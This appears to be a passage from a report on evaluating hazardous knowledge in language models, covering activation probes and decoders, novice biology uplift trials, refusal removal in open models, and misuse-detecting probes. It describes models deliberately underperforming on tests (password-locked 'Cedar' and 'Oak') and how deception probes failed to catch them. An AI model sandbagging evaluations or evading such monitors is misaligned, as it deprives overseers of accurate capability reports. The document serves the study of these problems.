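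A decoder can also give a correct answer that the tested model hasn't learned. Suppose an evaluator gives the decoder the hidden states for the vinegar question and asks which gas forms. The decoder may infer from them that the text mentioned vinegar and baking soda, then answer "carbon dioxide" using chemistry learned in its own training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this reconstruction of the text as a reason such decoders are hard to evaluate.

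*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses a control in which the decoder gets the original text and the same question, but no hidden states. If the decoder does equally well, the hidden states added nothing. The study found this for some tasks in earlier research.

This is a serious problem for hazardous knowledge because Karvonen and colleagues build each decoder from a version of the model under test, so the decoder probably knows much of the same biology. It could score well on WMDP questions without using the hidden states. The method is better suited to secrets the decoder has never seen, such as a word taught only to the tested model. For other facts, the evaluator should also run the decoder on hidden states from a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If the decoder still gives the same correct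 answers, it is drawing on its own knowledge.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the hidden-state patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does, and called these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" appears in the J-space, its model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities.

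The J-space might reveal the unstated steps in solving a problem that requires several facts. But Anthropic reports that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts, which make up much of what an evaluator wants to measure. If the answer to a simple factual question doesn't appear there, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

### Removing underperformance without detecting it

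Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models. Two (Cedar and Oak) underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest. A second team had to work out which were which without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five, though it could compare them with a smaller model it knew to be honest.

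In the first phase, the second team had 160 hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The deception probes had pointed to Cedar, but the team, with good reason, didn't rely on them. One honest model set off the probes because it had a harmless habit of using double negatives and repeating answer options. Another looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations.

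In the second phase, the team could train the models. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose even above those it got with its password, and the team classified it correctly. But the team now misclassified Oak, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the relevant test. It finished with two of five classifications correct.

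When the researchers later trained Oak on one example from that test, a set of computer security challenges, its score rose by about 35 points, although giving it the password had raised the score by only 13. Much of the rise must therefore have been ordinary improvement. After the same kind of training, one of the honest models gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the smaller honest model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A cutoff on the size of the gain would therefore not cleanly separate 13 points of withheld ability from 10 points of improvement.

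Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance was easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself as a precaution. Some of the resulting rise in score may be ordinary improvement. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do for an attacker can accept that, because the attacker could train the model too, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is deceptive can't.

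The recommendation rests on a few models, and the researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Training on examples from other tests helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with selective underperformance like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either model.

Harmless examples can replace hazardous ones only if the model withholds answers in both subjects. Le and colleagues could fit their edit on school science and apply it to hazardous biology because their models did this. A model that underperforms only on virology answers school science questions honestly, so those questions can't be used to fit the edit. Evaluators would need correct examples from virology, which only a few specialists can supply for the most sensitive questions.

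## What represented knowledge says about dangerous capability

Suppose specialists supply the labels, and a probe of a model picks the correct option on 70 percent of restricted virology questions and passes every control. The model then represents many of the answers. Determining whether it could help someone cause harm requires other kinds of evidence.

### From a correct option to a completed task

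A school experiment can stand in for a dangerous one. Vinegar and baking soda produce carbon dioxide, which can inflate a balloon.

| Step | Balloon example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The model picks carbon dioxide from four gases | A multiple-choice test, or a probe that beats its controls |
| Producing | Asked how to fill a balloon without blowing, it suggests the two ingredients | Open-ended questions with expert marking |
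| Combining | It works out the amounts and the order of steps | Long tasks with a result that someone can check |
| Carrying out | A person follows the advice and the balloon fills | A trial of people working with and without the model |

A knowledge probe gives evidence only about the first step. Whoever wrote the question has already decided what to ask and put the right answer among the options. In *Inside-Out*, the probe sometimes ranked first an answer that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts.

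Current models seem to have a similar gap between knowing and deciding. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. In each, an AI agent saw what a laboratory knew at some point in a project and had to choose the next step. Its choice was marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues report that one-sentence hints showed the agents had the necessary knowledge. If so, a knowledge probe would overestimate their performance on this task. But a hint can also give away part of the answer, and a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's would have lost marks.

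Open-ended answers are also harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested whether language models could judge what information remained in a biology assistant's answers. None met the study's preset standards for accuracy and consistency, so evaluators still need experts to make these judgments. Mahato also argues that benchmark results alone can't support claims about human capability or biological risk.

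The more facts a plan depends on, the more likely a model is to get at least one wrong. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each fact right and its errors are independent, it will get all the facts right in a plan that depends on ten of them only about 11 percent of the time. An expert might notice and fix the mistakes, but a novice might not.

### What short questions leave out

*Procedural knowledge* is knowing how to do something, including what to change when a step fails. *Tacit knowledge* is the part of this that people learn through practice and rarely write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Four-option questions test both poorly because each needs one short, settled answer. A probe trained and tested on such questions therefore also measures both poorly.

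Benchmarks can get closer to laboratory work by using raw data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that do this. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and OpenAI argues that tests based on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. However, interpreting data is different from handling the samples.

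### Answers that take more than one pass

A probe usually reads hidden states from a single pass through the question. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes anything. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and each new token gets its own pass, which can use the steps already written.

The hidden states at the end of a question may not contain the answer even if the model can reliably work it out. Suppose the question is how much baking soda will produce 6 litres of carbon dioxide at room temperature. A mole of gas (a standard number of molecules) fills about 24 litres, so 6 litres is a quarter of a mole. Each molecule of carbon dioxide takes one unit of baking soda, and a mole of baking soda weighs 84 grams, so the answer is 21 grams. A probe placed after the reasoning would probably find this number, but by then it would also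 be in the text.

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. Switching on their optional thinking mode improves the smaller model's mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points without changing its weights.

Tools create another gap between knowledge and capability, because an agent that can search the web doesn't need to have the fact in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for instance, did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Finding nothing with a probe in such a model is therefore little evidence of what it could do with a search engine. Evaluators need to test the model with the tools its users will have.

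### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on the last step comes from trials with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

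The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

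Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. So few people succeeded that this doesn't show the models were useless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the rate or cut it by about three quarters. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them.

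Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

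The evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them things that text did not. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skills.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests that bad advice was also a major obstacle. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before starting lab work. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main problem.

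Many of the 56, however, had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The people who made the right choices may have been better at practical work, so 41 percent could be too high for the whole group. Choosing correctly was also not enough, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

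Choosing the fragments required comparing long sequences, which is closer to reasoning than to recalling a fact. A probe could have found all the relevant textbook knowledge in these models without showing that their advice would fail. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

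### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave a much larger benefit on tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

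Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The results on written questions depend on only ten people.

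Models did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2 percent without them and 53.4 percent with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed the need to search for information, where a model could have helped most. Part of the instructions was also missing by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differ. Chance may explain part of the difference. If accuracy starts at 5 percent, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval is about a 2.4-fold increase, slightly below the high end of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task.

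Differences between the tasks probably explain more. In the computer study, an expert had already framed the problem, and a novice could succeed by copying a good answer. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and the best model alone scored higher than novices with models on most of the tests. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask, notice when the advice was wrong, and do the work by hand. They also had weeks to learn from videos and repeated attempts, which helped the internet group too.

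### How developers test for dangerous capability

The Apertus report documents how one developer handles these questions before a release. Xu and colleagues tried to measure what the models could do without their refusals, which offer little protection once the weights are public. They used WMDP as a rough measure of hazardous knowledge, and the results for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, show how little refusal affects such a test:

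| Stage of later training | Refusals of borderline requests | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example conversations | 3.6 | 51.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 50.7 |
| Training on preferred answers | 79.0 | 53.4 |
| Training on the project's published principles | 81.5 | 53.4 |

The refusal rate rose by 78 points while the WMDP score barely changed, as expected, because WMDP uses only the scores the model gives to the answer options. In tests of written advice, a refusal leaves nothing to mark, so Xu and colleagues made versions of the models with the refusals removed. They tested these versions by hand in five languages and gave access to outside specialists, including a government laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear threats and a private cybersecurity company.

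The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons. Xu and colleagues judged that none of the recipes they examined was complete enough to follow at home, and that none went beyond what is already on the web. The cybersecurity company found the models of limited use to attackers. These judgements are closer to the real concern than a WMDP score, but outsiders can't easily check them because the marking criteria, which could help attackers, are not public.

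Xu and colleagues also left biological weapons out of their own weapons tests, on the view that making such weapons requires specialised equipment. That may be reasonable for models of this size, but the decision relies on an assumption about attackers without measuring the models.

Removing refusals shows what the released weights can already do. An attacker might also train the model on specialist papers, so in a worst-case test evaluators do the same before measuring what it can do, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. A knowledge probe could help evaluators decide how much effort to put into such tests. If the probe finds many answers that the model doesn't give even with refusals removed, they have good reason to try further prompts and training before accepting its low score.

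The Apertus developers do use probes, but to detect invented facts and text that is about to collapse into repetition. The probe for invented facts initially failed on the 8-billion-parameter model, although the same method had worked on a Llama model of similar size. The values in the Apertus model's hidden states grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the developers rescaled the hidden states and corrected the numerical precision, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90. An evaluator who used a knowledge probe without these corrections might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

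### Probes that flag dangerous requests

Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how these probes were trained. The labels classify the user's request, so a probe can be right even if the model lacks the knowledge to carry out the attack.

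These probes are attractive because they reuse hidden states the model already computes, so they add little compute. The best probes matched the accuracy of a separate language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Passing only the 8 percent of requests with the least certain probe scores to the separate model lowered the error rate further, although the error bars were wide.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A standard probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt can have little effect on the result. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues' alternative uses the highest-scoring token, which here would give 5. However, their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who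 adapted to the probes.

Length may cause the same problem for knowledge probes. A probe trained on 60-token exam questions may not work at the end of a long conversation or research report, so evaluators should test it on such texts before using it there.

### What outsiders would need

Kramár and colleagues could build their probes because they work for the company that runs Gemini. Outsiders normally see only the model's replies. Training a probe on an open model and applying it to a closed one wouldn't help them, because they would still need the closed model's hidden states, and the two models would encode information differently.

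The amount of data is small. WMDP's chemistry questions make 1,632 question-option pairs. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, saving one hidden state per pair takes about 13 megabytes for one layer and about 430 megabytes for all 32. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle, because a developer may not want to release hidden states and an institute may not want to hand over restricted questions. They could run the institute's code on the developer's computers, inside an environment that neither side can copy from, and release only the scores.

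Hidden states alone would be enough to fit a probe but not to check it properly. The evaluator would also need:

- an early checkpoint or a model that never learned the material, as a control
- the output scores for each option, to find out whether the probe adds anything to them
- permission to change hidden states and to train a copy of the model, for tests of whether it uses the information and whether unlearned facts return
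- a description of any filters around the model, and a way to run it without them
- some assurance that the model under test is the one the public uses

Apertus already meets most of these needs, because its developers publish the weights and the checkpoints from each training stage. Outsiders could run the same WMDP probe on the smaller model's checkpoints from before and after its refusal rate rose from 7.6 to 79 percent, to test directly whether refusal training leaves technical knowledge readable in the hidden states.
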